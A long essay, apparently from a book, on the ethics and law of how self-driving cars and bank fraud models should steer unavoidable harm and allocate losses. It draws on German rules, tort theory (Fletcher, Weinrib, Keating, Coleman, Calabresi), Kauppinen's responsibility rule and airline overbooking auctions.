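Many crashes threaten both people and property. Suppose a car can avoid a pedestrian only by scraping along a row of parked vehicles. If the planner measures all losses in money, with a paralysing injury at $5 million and a scrape at $2,000, then 2,500 scrapes are as bad as one paralysing injury. A single crash would not involve that many scrapes, but a fleet of cars could face the same trade-off if each scrape avoided a 1 in 2,500 chance of paralysing someone.

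The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argued in a 2014 article, *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?*, that small losses to many people don't always add up to outweigh one grave loss. On his view, a person's claim counts against another's only if it is strong enough relative to it. One test is whether the person could reasonably put their own loss first. A man may refuse to give up his legs to save a stranger's life, but he may not let a stranger die to save his car's paint. So no number of scratched cars can outweigh a life, but many lost legs might.

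His view has some awkward consequences. Scratches may count against a sprained wrist, a sprain against a broken leg, and a broken leg against paralysis, even though scratches don't count against paralysis. Adding another option can then change which of the original options is best.

The view also seems to conflict with ordinary speed limits, which allow some deaths so that millions of journeys are quicker. A defender can reply that almost everyone gains from faster traffic and shares the risk. In the crash, by contrast, the owner of a parked car gains a little if the planner avoids it, while the pedestrian may lose the use of her legs. The reply is weaker for people who walk everywhere, because they gain less from fast traffic.

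In normal driving, the Munich planner weighs risk against speed and comfort, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. When every available path is too dangerous, the planner considers only the risk of injury. It never counts property damage as harm.

Ability to absorb a loss is a stronger reason for choosing what to hit when only property is at stake. If a car must hit either a supermarket's empty delivery van or a street trader's unattended stall, hitting the van would probably cause less hardship. The software could follow a simple rule, such as preferring to hit vehicles with a company's markings, without knowing anyone's bank balance. The choice hardly matters, though, if the manufacturer promptly pays for all the damage.

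### German rules and public opinion

In June 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published a report with 20 guidelines. Under those listed by iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre, cars should damage property rather than injure people. In an unavoidable accident, they must not distinguish between individuals by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

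Engineering News' *What’s right and what’s wrong in a world where machines drive us* reports that the commission thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable. So a car may injure one person rather than three, as long as it doesn't consider who they are. The commission also said that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

One reason for these limits is that the German constitution protects human dignity. Under this protection, the state may not treat a person as a mere means, and all people have equal worth. Von Ungern-Sternberg notes that letting algorithms decide who lives could therefore look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others.

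Germany made part of this binding in 2021, when it added section 1e to its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The section requires self-driving vehicles to have a system that avoids and reduces harm. If the vehicle can't avoid harming something, the system must put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering someone's life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. A 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains a similar ban and adds that vehicles must not prioritize the people inside over those outside.

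These rules would probably stop a car from targeting a pedestrian because she is richer. They may not cover a helmet or the make of a car, which are not obviously personal characteristics. A car could therefore still target the sturdier vehicle, as in Lin's example, as long as its software counted this as reducing harm.

Rules like these also conflict with some popular preferences. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. They preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people of higher social status. They spared executives more often than homeless people, and the gap was larger in countries with more economic inequality.

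A rule based on ability to absorb harm would instead have the car hit the executive. But the experiment doesn't show that people want cars to consider status, because players had to choose one group or the other and could not ask for equal treatment. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered equal treatment as an option in a 2020 study, most people chose it.

Paulo and Kirchmair later wrote a book about regulating such dilemmas. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, quotes their view that the public has to decide whom to save, whether it likes it or not. A public decision would be more legitimate than one by a car company. But if the public voted to spare executives, protecting people's equal worth would be a reason to overrule the vote.

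### Risk in mixed traffic

A self-driving car's planner can shift risk from the rich to the poor without data on anyone's income. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey considers the years in which self-driving and ordinary cars share the road. He expects the first owners of self-driving cars to be richer than average. If these cars always protect their own occupants, the people in ordinary cars will bear more of the danger.

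In one of his cases, a bus with a driver and 30 passengers strays into the path of a self-driving car on a cliff road. If the car keeps going, there is a 90% chance that the bus driver will swerve back, lose control and go over the cliff, killing everyone on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus will almost certainly be safe. A car that always puts its occupant first would keep going, even though the expected number of deaths would be about 28, compared with about 0.1 for its own occupant if it hit the wall.

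Berkey thinks companies should program cars to spread risk as equally as possible among everyone who might be hurt, unless there is a strong moral reason not to. One such reason is that an unequal distribution would reduce total harm. Another is that pedestrians and cyclists put others in much less danger than drivers do, so it may be right for drivers to bear more of the risk.

Berkey gives wealth a limited role in this argument and doesn't propose that a car should seek out rich people to hit. If everyone could afford a self-driving car, he would give its occupants some priority because they would have chosen the safer technology. People who can't afford one have made no such choice, so he sees no reason for them to get less of the benefit.

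Berkey also considers the objection that manufacturers already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants but put other people at greater risk. He finds these sales troubling too, because he thinks safety relative to other road users should not be for sale. A stronger objection is that self-driving cars might make everyone safer, including people in ordinary cars, but buyers might refuse a car that doesn't put them first. Berkey agrees that selling cars that favor their owners would then be better than having no self-driving cars. But he doubts that these are the only options, because a car programmed to treat everyone equally would still be much safer for its owner than an ordinary one, and companies could explain this to buyers.

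That prediction about buyers is harder to rely on when companies compete. Berkey says that a company must not be the first to sell cars that favour their occupants, but that once one company does so, it is probably permissible for the others to follow. There is therefore a strong case for a legal rule that applies to all of them, like the one in the EU regulation.

### Casey's liability-minimising car

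Casey thinks debates about ethics miss what will influence manufacturers. A company that wants to maximise profit minimises the harm it has to pay for, rather than harm itself. Casey borrows the idea from Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who doesn't care about ethics but wants to avoid paying damages and going to prison.

In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road in front of a self-driving car. The car can hit them or swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger. Under strict liability, the company pays for every injury, and one victim costs less than five, so the car swerves. Some places instead allow a defence of *contributory negligence*, under which victims get nothing if their own carelessness helped to cause the accident. The teenagers' injuries would then cost the company nothing, while the passenger's would cost it money, so the car hits the teenagers. The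 rule about who pays changes who is hurt, even though the possible injuries are the same.

Harm steering and loss allocation are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because a company can predict how a court will allocate losses after a crash and steer harm accordingly.

Casey admits that his account is simplified, and that insurance, legal uncertainty, technical limits and bad publicity also affect what companies do. He thinks these factors complicate companies' calculations without making them more ethical. His real-world evidence is thin. He cites Tesla's decision to link Autopilot's speed to the legal limit, but this shows a company following a rule, not choosing the victim who would cost it least. The reaction to von Hugo's remarks suggests that publicity can matter a lot. Still, the incentive Casey describes is real, and it would matter more if cars could predict damages accurately.

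### How judges treat self-driving cars

Most American states have replaced contributory negligence with *comparative negligence*, which reduces a careless victim's compensation by her share of the blame. In many of these states, she gets nothing if she is more to blame than the defendant. The amount a company has to pay therefore depends on how judges and juries divide the blame.

Rachlinski and Wistrich tested this with 967 judges, mostly American. One group read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had dazzled either the taxi's human driver or, if it drove itself, its sensors. The judges learned that both kinds of taxi had similar accident rates. On average, they put 52% of the blame on the self-driving taxi and 43% on the one with a human driver. The pedestrian would receive some compensation if the taxi got at least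 half the blame. It got that much from 67% of the judges when it drove itself and 51% when a person drove it.

A second group of judges set damages for pain and suffering in a case where the taxi company had accepted full liability. The average award was $330,000 when the car drove itself and $256,000 when a human drove. A few very large awards raised these averages, and the median was $100,000 for both types of taxi. But 13% of judges awarded nothing against the human-driven taxi, compared with 6% against the self-driving one, and the overall difference in awards was statistically significant.

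Judges might reasonably expect more of software than of a dazzled human driver, which could explain some of the extra blame. Higher damages for the same injury are harder to justify. The owner's ability to pay can't explain the difference, because the same company owned both kinds of taxi. However, the judges read only short summaries, and some said they needed more information.

Differences of this size could change what Casey's car does. Suppose it must either hit three careless pedestrians or swerve and injure its one passenger, and full damages are the same for each person. A pedestrian who wins in court gets 60% of full damages, and the passenger gets all of them. If each pedestrian has a 67% chance of winning, the company expects to pay the three of them $3 \times 0.67 \times 0.6$, or about 1.21 times one person's full damages. Injuring the passenger is cheaper, so the car swerves.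 If judges treated the car like a human driver, each pedestrian's chance of winning would be 51%. The company would then expect to pay them only 0.92 times one person's full damages, so the car would hit them. In this example, the judges' bias against self-driving cars protects the pedestrians but causes the passenger to be injured.

### When the poorer victim is cheaper

Casey's argument can also be extended to victims with different incomes, though the following example is not his. Suppose a car must kill one of two people, each of whom would have worked for another 20 years. One earns $30,000 a year and the other $150,000. If damages depend only on lost earnings, and we ignore inflation and interest, the company would pay $600,000 for the first death and $3 million for the second, so it saves $2.4 million if the car hits the poorer person.

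This is the opposite of sending harm to the person best able to absorb it. The company would even accept a much greater chance of killing the poorer person, since a 50% chance of killing him has an expected cost of $300,000, the same as a 10% chance of killing the richer one. If the company also owed $1 million in other damages for each death, regardless of income, the totals would be $1.6 million and $4 million, and the richer person's death would cost 2.5 times as much instead of five times. The death of a retired person or a full-time parent might still cost the company less than either.

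A self-driving car can't see a stranger's salary, but the company that programs it could still make it favor richer people. The car could leave smaller safety margins around old cars than around new ones, or drive more cautiously in expensive districts. Each change would look like an ordinary technical setting, so the company could give poorer people less protection without stating that as a policy.

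A ban like Germany's on weighing personal characteristics would help only if it covered these substitutes. A regulator could look for them with the same kind of paired test as for a fraud model, changing only the model of the car or the price of nearby houses. A design rule could also require the planner to measure harm by injury severity and never by expected payouts. The Munich planner already does this, but engineers might still adjust its other settings to reduce the company's legal bills.

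Punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, are another deterrent. In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Pinto, a small car with a vulnerable fuel tank, but the judge cut this to $3.5 million. The threat works best when a company leaves evidence that it put a price on its customers' lives, and is less effective when the same calculation is hidden in a trained model.

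The law could remove a company's financial incentive to have its cars hit the poorer person by charging it the same amount for every death, say $1.8 million, and putting the money into a fund. The fund could still replace each family's lost income, paying $600,000 to a poorer victim's family and $3 million to a richer victim's. It would break even if equal numbers of richer and poorer people died.

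A uniform charge would also deal with Casey's example of the teenagers if the company had to pay it even when the victims were careless. The company would then gain nothing by driving into careless people. The fund could still pay careless victims less, so they would have a financial reason to look before crossing.

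## The objection from corrective justice

Many legal philosophers think that a duty to repair a loss arises from what one person did to another, not from who can best afford it. This view is known as *corrective justice*. If the law assigns losses to whoever can best absorb them, a carmaker pays because it can afford to, which these philosophers think cannot create a duty to pay the victim's family. If the carmaker instead owes the same charge for every death, it pays because its car killed someone, which they think can create that duty.

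### Risks that run one way

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) complained that his fellow scholars wanted to shift accident costs to whichever party would suffer least from paying them. He said they had largely stopped asking why it is just to make one person pay rather than her neighbours.

His own answer compares the risks that people impose on each other. If two people expose each other to about the same danger, neither has a claim when injured by it. If one exposes the other to much more danger than he faces in return, the other has a right to compensation when it injures her. A court must then check whether the person who imposed the danger has an excuse, such as having had no way to know about it. The court doesn't consider how useful his activity was or how much money he has.

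For example, someone whose plane crashes into a house must pay even if he flew carefully, because houses pose no danger to planes. When two planes collide in mid-air, each has endangered the other, so a pilot pays only if he flew negligently and added to the usual danger. Fletcher thinks the same idea explains an English case in which a landowner had to pay after water from his new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. On this view, he would not have had to pay in a district full of mills and reservoirs.

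On this principle, the owner or maker of a self-driving car should pay when it hits a pedestrian, even if nobody could reasonably have prevented the crash. If two cars collide without negligence, each side bears its own losses. Strict liability between motorists would only replace their risk of suffering a loss with the risk of having to compensate someone else for one.

That assumes motorists endanger each other equally. Under the earlier crash formula, with the same invented constants, if the 2,500 kg SUV and the 1,000 kg hatchback hit each other at 60 km/h, the SUV's driver has a 3.6% chance of serious injury and the hatchback's driver has a 33% chance. If this counts as a one-way risk, the SUV's owner should pay for the hatchback driver's injuries even when both drove carefully. A rule based on ability to absorb might give the same result, since SUV owners are often richer. But under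 Fletcher's principle, a builder with no savings and a heavy old van would owe as much as a millionaire.

When a bank's fraud model blocks an honest tenant's rent payment, the tenant has exposed the bank to no comparable risk, so the bank should pay her late fee. A missed fraud is a harder case, because the thief created the danger and the bank only failed to stop it. The principle supports a refund from the bank only if offering fast payments counts as imposing a risk on customers, who also want fast payments. It therefore supports compensation for wrong blocks more clearly than for missed frauds, but the British refund rules cover only frauds.

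### Why this defendant and this victim?

The Canadian legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib has a more general argument about which reasons can justify a court's order. Weinrib (2001), in *Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A court that orders a defendant to compensate a plaintiff makes one decision about both of them. It doesn't take money from him and then, separately, give some to her.
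2. The reason he loses must therefore be the same as the reason she wins.
3. His deep pocket, or his power to spread losses, is a fact about him alone. It would be just as true if she had never met him.
4. So it cannot justify making him pay her.

The victim's need fails the test for the same reason, because it is a fact about her alone. Her right not to have him break her leg passes, since it explains both why she receives money and why he is the one who pays it.

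Weinrib follows Aristotle in contrasting corrective justice with *distributive justice*, which divides benefits and burdens by comparing people. Wealth and need are considerations of distributive justice, and the comparison can include any number of people. Someone who uses wealth to decide who should bear a loss therefore has no reason to consider only the defendant.

Suppose a thief tricks a pensioner out of the savings she keeps with a small building society. A huge bank across the street could absorb the loss far more easily, but few people would make it pay. A defender of absorption can reply that the rule should apply only to parties with some connection to the loss. That avoids the absurd result, but the defender has then conceded that wealth alone isn't enough reason to make a party pay.

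*Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* notes that American federal rules already bar evidence of a person's insurance as proof that he acted negligently. A legislature could still consider who has insurance when it chooses between negligence and strict liability.

Weinrib goes further and concludes that no distributive consideration can help justify liability. His argument shows that wealth alone can't create a debt to a particular victim. It is less convincing when a lawmaker is choosing a general rule for accidents in which both sides took care. On his account, a loss that violates no right gives the victim no claim, but the lawmaker still has to decide whether pedestrians have a right to compensation from careful drivers. Gardner, in *What is Tort Law For?*, also rejects the idea that distributive questions are foreign to tort law, and argues that tort law creates some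 of its own.

### Making those who profit pay

The American scholar Gregory Keating agrees with Fletcher that liability should depend on what people have done and not on who they are. But in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (1997), he argues that *enterprise liability* meets this requirement. Under this rule, a business pays for the injuries its activity causes, regardless of fault, and recovers the cost through its prices. The business chose to impose a risk for gain, and some injuries will follow however careful it is. If the people who happen to be injured must bear the losses themselves, the owners and customers benefit from the activity while someone else bears part of the burden.

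Keating (2001), in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, adds that the cost should not fall on unrelated activities either, which simple loss spreading would allow. Suppose a fleet of self-driving taxis has 100,000 regular riders and causes £2 million of unavoidable harm a year. To cover it, the riders would pay £20 each, or 30 million taxpayers would pay about 7p each. Taxation spreads the loss more thinly, but most of those taxpayers never use the taxis, so Keating would charge the riders.

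He still gives some weight to the ability to absorb harm, because he defends enterprise liability for businesses that can spread the cost among those who benefit. His argument is weaker for a startup that one claim could bankrupt.

Sharing the cost of compensation among everyone who benefits works well for blocked payments. All of a bank's customers gain from a model that stops fraud, but only a few have legitimate payments blocked. If a bank with a million customers wrongly blocks 5,000 payments a month, at an average cost to the customer of £100, full compensation would cost 50p per customer per month. It seems unfair to leave the 5,000 to pay for everyone's protection.

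Judges seem to find this kind of argument attractive. Keating cites a study by James Henderson, which found that American product liability opinions relied more on fairness than on efficiency. But the judges who appealed to fairness had more trouble explaining why it supported their decisions.

Weinrib could object that sharing burdens among those who benefit amounts to distributive justice. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, largely accepts the description. He thinks a fair law of accidents should focus more on how people share the burdens and benefits of risky activities, and less on correction. In practice, it is hard to decide who benefits. If self-driving taxis make the roads safer, for example, pedestrians benefit too.

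### Costs and wrongs

Jules Coleman, who taught with Calabresi at Yale, thinks the trouble began with the question Calabresi asked. Courts used to ask whether A should compensate B. According to Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (2005), Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents, and then treated their costs as the problem when he could have focused on harms, wrongs or violated rights.

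Coleman thinks that treating accidents only as a problem of costs leaves out the relationship between injurer and victim. A has a duty to take care not to injure B, and if he fails and injures her, he has a further duty to repair the loss. If only costs mattered, there would be no deep reason to bring the two together in court. The government could fine everyone who drives dangerously, whether or not they hit anybody, and pay every victim from a fund. Tort law would survive only because it is cheaper than putting a police officer at every junction. The fund could replace B's money, but A would never have to answer to her.

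He criticizes himself as well as Calabresi. In his early work he argued that corrective justice would allow the whole population to pay for losses caused by particular wrongdoers, and he now thinks that was a mistake.

Suppose a bank's model stops too many payments from people with irregular wages because the bank never tested it on them. One of them, a tenant, is charged a £50 late fee when her rent payment is stopped. A public fund covers her loss, and a regulator could fine the bank to make it more careful. She still seems to have a complaint against the bank that the fund's payment doesn't settle.

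Such a complaint is harder to find when the bank tested the model properly and chose a sensible threshold, so that the remaining wrong blocks are unavoidable. Coleman, though a leading critic of the focus on costs, sees a fairness argument for spreading unavoidable losses. Under negligence, victims bear these losses, which they did nothing to deserve, so that society can avoid wasting money on excessive precautions. He asks why anyone should conscript them in this way, and reads Calabresi's interest in loss spreading as partly an answer.

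### Calabresi's veto and Geistfeld's compensation

Calabresi did consider justice. Geistfeld quotes a footnote from the 1970 book that describes it as "a veto or constraint on what can be done to achieve cost reduction". On this view, an unjust plan fails however much money it saves. A lawmaker could then reject cars that aim for insured pedestrians without putting a price on the injustice. Coleman fairly complains that the book never makes clear what justice requires, since a court would need to know that before it could apply the veto to a bank that has missed a fraud.

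Geistfeld offers a more definite standard. He imagines a community of 100 people choosing between two rules. Rule 1 makes everyone better off by 1 unit of welfare. Rule 2 makes 99 people better off by 1.1 units each and one person worse off by 8. A planner who cares only about total welfare chooses Rule 2, because it yields 100.9 units instead of 100.

If the government must also respect each person's freedom to lead a life of their own, the one loser matters separately, and those who gain should compensate her. Ideally they would get her agreement first, but drivers can't negotiate with every pedestrian. Tort law therefore has to set fair terms for an exchange that it forces on people. Geistfeld argues that in a wide range of cases, the driver compensates the pedestrian by taking reasonable care, which lowers her risk, rather than by paying her after an injury.

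This account gives absorption only limited support. It would protect an individual from large sacrifices for other people's small gains. But if reasonable care is full compensation, the victim of an unavoidable accident has already received what the driver owed her, however wealthy the driver is. Requiring a rich, careful driver to pay needs a different argument, such as Keating's.

### The firework case

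In *Toward A Unified Theory of Torts*, Calabresi (2007) answers Coleman by describing two old kinds of English lawsuit. *Trespass* covered direct injuries, whether or not the injurer was at fault, and he sees it as corrective justice. *Trespass on the case* applied to innkeepers, employers and the owners of foul-smelling works, among others. He thinks society wanted these people to be more careful but did not want to hang them, and that letting victims collect damages was a convenient way to get someone to sue. In time, victims came to think of the damages as their right.

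In 1773, an English court heard a case in which someone had thrown a lighted firework at another person. That person threw it away from himself, a third person did the same, and it exploded and injured the plaintiff. The injury was too indirect for trespass, and trespass on the case did not cover intentional wrongs. But people were by then used to compensation for indirect injuries caused by carelessness, so refusing it for a deliberate act seemed absurd. Several judges stretched the old categories to let the plaintiff recover damages.

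Calabresi admits that his explanation may be fanciful. If it is right, people's sense of what others owe them comes partly from rules that lawmakers adopted for other reasons. British bank customers may likewise come to see a refund for fraud as something their bank owes them. The feeling that a new rule is unjust would then be weaker evidence against it, since the feeling might fade as people got used to the rule. But this doesn't answer Weinrib, whose argument is about what can count as a reason for liability, not what victims expect.

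One way to avoid the conflict is to separate the charges on risky activities from the compensation victims receive, as the uniform charge and fund for road deaths would do. Calabresi calls the general idea "New Zealand with steroids", after the country that replaced lawsuits over many ordinary accidents with a public scheme. He isn't sure societies would want it, and he agrees with Coleman that they would lose something valuable by abandoning corrective justice.

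In *A Broader View of the Cathedral*, Calabresi (2014) argues that corrective justice can't stand alone, because nobody can tell when a private wrong has occurred without some public decision about which conduct is acceptable. For example, before a tenant blocked by a bank's fraud model can say that the bank wronged her, someone has to decide how often the model is allowed to make mistakes.

### No-fault schemes

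The objection has much less force against workers' compensation and similar no-fault schemes. Weinrib (1989), in *Understanding Tort Law*, distinguishes tort law from accident law in general, which also includes insurance contracts and special compensation schemes. He objects to treating tort law as a tool for spreading losses, but a legislature that creates a compensation fund isn't using tort law. It could tax the rich most heavily to pay for the fund without showing that they had wronged anyone.

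Coleman also accepts that a society could give up tort law if it found some other way to express people's responsibility to one another. According to *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, Keating goes further in *Reasonableness and Risk* and denies that compensation schemes conflict with the moral structure of tort law.

The British refund rules fall in between. A regulator wrote them, and they don't depend on a bank's fault, but the sending and receiving banks still pay a particular customer. The money passed through those banks, which gives them a link to the loss that other banks lack.

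### Paying for a dock and hitting a person

In a Minnesota case from 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship battered the dock and did $500 of damage. The court accepted that the captain had acted reasonably but still made the shipowner pay. Fletcher attributes the result to the fact that the ship endangered the dock in a way that the dock did not endanger the ship.

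The case involved both harm steering and loss allocation. The captain steered the harm towards the dock, which was sensible because he would otherwise have risked the ship. The court then allocated the loss to the shipowner, which left the dock's owner about as well off as before. Neither decision depended on who was richer.

If the captain had crushed a dockworker instead, no payment could have fully repaired the harm, so the objection is stronger against harm steering than against loss allocation. Weinrib counts bodily integrity among the rights that private law protects, and he doesn't base those rights on the holder's welfare. A rich pedestrian therefore has the same claim against the car as a poor one. Her wealth can be a reason to tax her more, because a tax takes only money and other people in her position pay it too, but it is not a reason to injure her.

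Corrective justice gives no complete answer when the car must hit one of two innocent people, because hitting either one would infringe an equal right. It only rules out wealth and insurance as reasons for the choice.

### Shifting the risk to whoever created it

What a person did before a crash might be a better reason to expose them to risk than their ability to absorb harm. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that when somebody must bear a risk, a driver should normally shift it towards a person who is responsible for creating the situation and away from people who are not.

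In Kauppinen's case *Reckless*, three students race each other home from a party and jump over a wall in front of Ricky's truck. She can't brake in time, so she must either hit them or swerve onto the footpath and hit Sven, who is walking back to work. Swerving would endanger one life instead of three, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong. The students chose to take a risk for fun and Sven did nothing risky, so it would be unfair to make him bear the harm. The students don't deserve to die, but by acting recklessly they have lost the right to have the risk shifted to someone else.

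In *Lost Runners*, three marathon runners jump a barrier in front of Billy's car. Misleading signs have sent them off the course, and they have good reason to believe the road is closed. Billy can avoid them only by hitting Ned, who is walking back to work. Nobody is morally responsible for this danger, so all four have equal claims, and Billy should steer towards Ned to spare the larger number.

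The runners created the danger, just as the students did. But a person is responsible in Kauppinen's sense only if she could have known that her action might create such a danger, acted voluntarily, and had an alternative that would not have burdened her or others too much. The runners are not responsible, because they could not have known. If the students had been fleeing a terrorist attack, they would not be responsible either, because they would have had no reasonable alternative.

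### The car's own user

Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to the person inside a self-driving car. Jerry maintains his car well, but freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or go into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry chose to travel by car and could have known that cars sometimes endanger other people, so he is slightly responsible for the danger, though not to blame, while Janey isn't responsible at all. A neutral person who could steer the car by remote control should therefore send it into the ravine, and the programmer is in the same position. So the car should, by default, favour the outsider over its user.

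A human driver in Jerry's position might be allowed to save herself, because morality might not require people to give up their own lives. A programmer gives up nothing, so that permission doesn't apply. For the same reason, Kauppinen would not let users choose a setting that guarantees their own survival.

The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued that someone like Jerry did only what other users do and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may clear Jerry of blame without making it fair to pass the risk to Janey. But because Jerry's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests that a lottery could decide whom the car endangers, with perhaps a 4/5 chance for Jerry and 1/5 for Janey. His argument supports setting Jerry's chance above 1/2, but not at 4/5 in particular.

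This default goes further than the EU regulation, which only bars cars from putting their passengers first. Kauppinen's own conditions also limit it. If the other person is driving too, both have chosen a risky activity, so the car has no general reason to favour either of them. And if Jerry can't walk and has no other way to reach a hospital, he may have had no reasonable alternative to the car, in which case he would be no more responsible than Janey.

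The table compares this rule with one that minimizes total loss of wellbeing and takes account of wealth and insurance. The last two cases extend Kauppinen's idea and are not his own examples.

| Who should bear the harm? | Responsibility rule | Absorption rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three reckless students or Sven | The students | Sven, because one death is a smaller loss than three |
| Three lost runners or Ned | Ned | Ned |
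| Jerry or Janey | Jerry, or a lottery weighted against him | Whichever of them would lose less |
| A poor, reckless jaywalker or a rich pedestrian on the pavement | The jaywalker | The rich pedestrian |
| A customer who ignored fraud warnings, or the bank | The customer | The bank |

The rules clearly agree only in the case of the lost runners, because nobody is responsible in that case. In the last case, the British refund rules combine the two approaches by making exceptions for careless and vulnerable customers.

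Applied strictly, the responsibility rule would have Ricky kill three students to spare Sven a broken wrist. Kauppinen can avoid this harsh result because he treats the rule as a presumption that other moral reasons can override, and he accepts that responsibility comes in degrees. But a programmer would need to know how much extra harm to the students would justify a small injury to Sven, and Kauppinen gives no figure.

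### Whether a car can judge responsibility

To follow the rule, a car would have to work out what people knew and intended, as well as what they did. Kauppinen thought humans were fairly good at this. On a crowded train, for example, we resent a passenger who pushes us because he wasn't paying attention, but not one who lost his balance. Kauppinen doubted that cars of the time or the near future could pick up such cues in time.

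He was writing when self-driving cars still sometimes misread traffic lights, and machine perception has improved greatly since. A car today might recognise a runner's race number or have live data on road closures. But the deciding fact in *Lost Runners* is a misleading sign back along the course, which neither a car nor a human driver can see at the moment of the crash. People also disagree about responsibility even when they have plenty of time to consider it. Rachlinski and Wistrich's judges split over whether the taxi or the jaywalker deserved more of the blame.

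A simple calculation shows how confident a car would need to be. Let $q$ be the probability that the three people in the road are reckless and not lost, and suppose that whoever the car hits will die. Even if the deaths of reckless people counted for nothing, hitting the three would cause $3(1-q)$ innocent deaths on average, compared with one if the car swerved. Staying on course is better only if

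$$3(1-q) < 1,$$

which means that $q$ must be above 67%. If a reckless person's death counts a fifth as much as an innocent person's, the car must be more than 83% sure.

Kauppinen thinks it might be acceptable to allow self-driving cars on the roads before they can make these judgements, even if they sometimes harm the wrong person, provided such cases are rare enough and the cars save enough lives. Another option is to make humans take over in places where cars are likely to meet pedestrians. He expects that this would cause more accidents overall but save some innocent people. Favouring outsiders over the user is much easier to program, because the car usually only has to identify who is inside it and doesn't have to infer what a stranger was thinking.

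## Paying people in advance to take the loss

An airline with too many passengers can offer money for seats and see who accepts. It doesn't have to guess who can best put up with a delay, whereas a self-driving car has to guess what the people around it know and intend, and a bank has to guess whose rent is due. The passenger who volunteers suffers the delay and the airline pays for it, so harm steering and loss allocation happen in one agreement that both sides chose.

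### The overbooked flight

Airlines sell more tickets than seats because some passengers never turn up. When too many arrive, somebody has to stay behind. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, says that when American Airlines staff found no volunteers, they used to pick whoever they vaguely thought would be least inconvenienced. This was a crude way to look for the people best able to absorb the loss. The practice made passengers so angry that airlines overbooked very little and flew with many empty seats, according to an article from the University of Illinois, where the economist Julian Simon taught.

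In 1968 Simon proposed that passengers write down the lowest payment they would accept to take a later flight, and that the airline choose the lowest bidders. The American rule that airlines must first ask for volunteers dates to 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Airline Passenger Denied Boarding*. In practice, airlines usually raise an open offer until enough people accept. Cass Sunstein, in a column excerpted by PJ Media (2017), thought a full auction would be hard to run and stressful for travellers.

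Suppose a flight is two seats short and the next one leaves four hours later. Five passengers are still at the gate:

| Passenger | Lowest acceptable payment | Fare |
|---|---|---|
| Student with no plans | $150 | $120 |
| Tourist | $250 | $300 |
| Retired teacher meeting a friend | $400 | $200 |
| Consultant with a client meeting | $900 | $600 |
| Mourner on her way to a funeral | $3,000 | Free, with air miles |

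The airline offers $100 and nobody accepts. The student accepts at $200 and the tourist at $300. If both get the final offer, the airline pays $600 for delays that the volunteers value at $400. Choosing two passengers at random would cause an average loss of $1,880. Bumping the two with the cheapest tickets, the student and the mourner, would cause a loss of $3,150.

With sealed bids, if the airline pays each winner her own bid, the student has a reason to ask for $240 instead of $150. The airline can remove that reason by paying both winners the lowest losing bid, which is $400. The student's bid then affects whether she wins but not how much she gets, so she can't gain by exaggerating. This costs the airline $800.

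Real payments are similar in size. Dorf on Law's *The Game Theory of Overbooking* (2009) mentions a passenger who gave up a seat for $450. econlife's *Overbooking Solutions* (2022) counts 4,979 volunteers in the last quarter of 2020, when few people were flying, and 72,972 in the latest figures then available.

eCFR's *Part 250—Oversales*, the current American rule, lets airlines offer volunteers any amount. An airline that bumps someone against her will on a domestic flight, and gets her there more than two hours late, generally owes her at least four times her fare or $2,150, whichever is lower. It may choose whom to bump by fare paid or frequent-flyer status, which measure a passenger's value to the airline better than her ability to wait.

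The legal minimum can give an airline a reason to stop the auction too early. In the example, bumping the student and the mourner would cost $960, because a free ticket counts as the lowest cash fare in the cabin. If every passenger except the student wanted at least $700, buying two seats would cost $1,400. The airline would save $440 by giving up on volunteers, and the mourner would get $480 for a delay she would not have accepted for less than $3,000. The rule requires airlines to bump as few people as practicable, but it sets no minimum offer to volunteers.

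The best-known failure came in April 2017, when United Airlines needed four seats on a full flight from Chicago. It offered up to $800 to passengers who would give up their seats, found too few volunteers and chose passengers itself. Security officers dragged one of them, David Dao, off the plane and injured him. United later raised its maximum offer to $10,000. American rules now bar airlines from removing a passenger who checked in on time and whose boarding pass the gate agent has accepted, except for reasons such as safety or misconduct.

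### Lower bills for losing power first

Under an interruptible power contract, a customer pays less for electricity and lets the grid company cut the supply when there isn't enough. Customers agree to this months before an emergency, so when one happens the software can work from a list of those who agreed and doesn't have to estimate anyone's hardship.

Suppose a grid company offers customers 10% off their annual electricity bills in return for about 20 hours of power cuts. A cement works with an £800,000 bill that loses £3,000 per hour of cuts would give up £60,000 to save £80,000, so it signs. A chip maker with the same bill that loses £50,000 an hour refuses. A family with a ventilator at home also refuses, without having to prove anything to the grid company.

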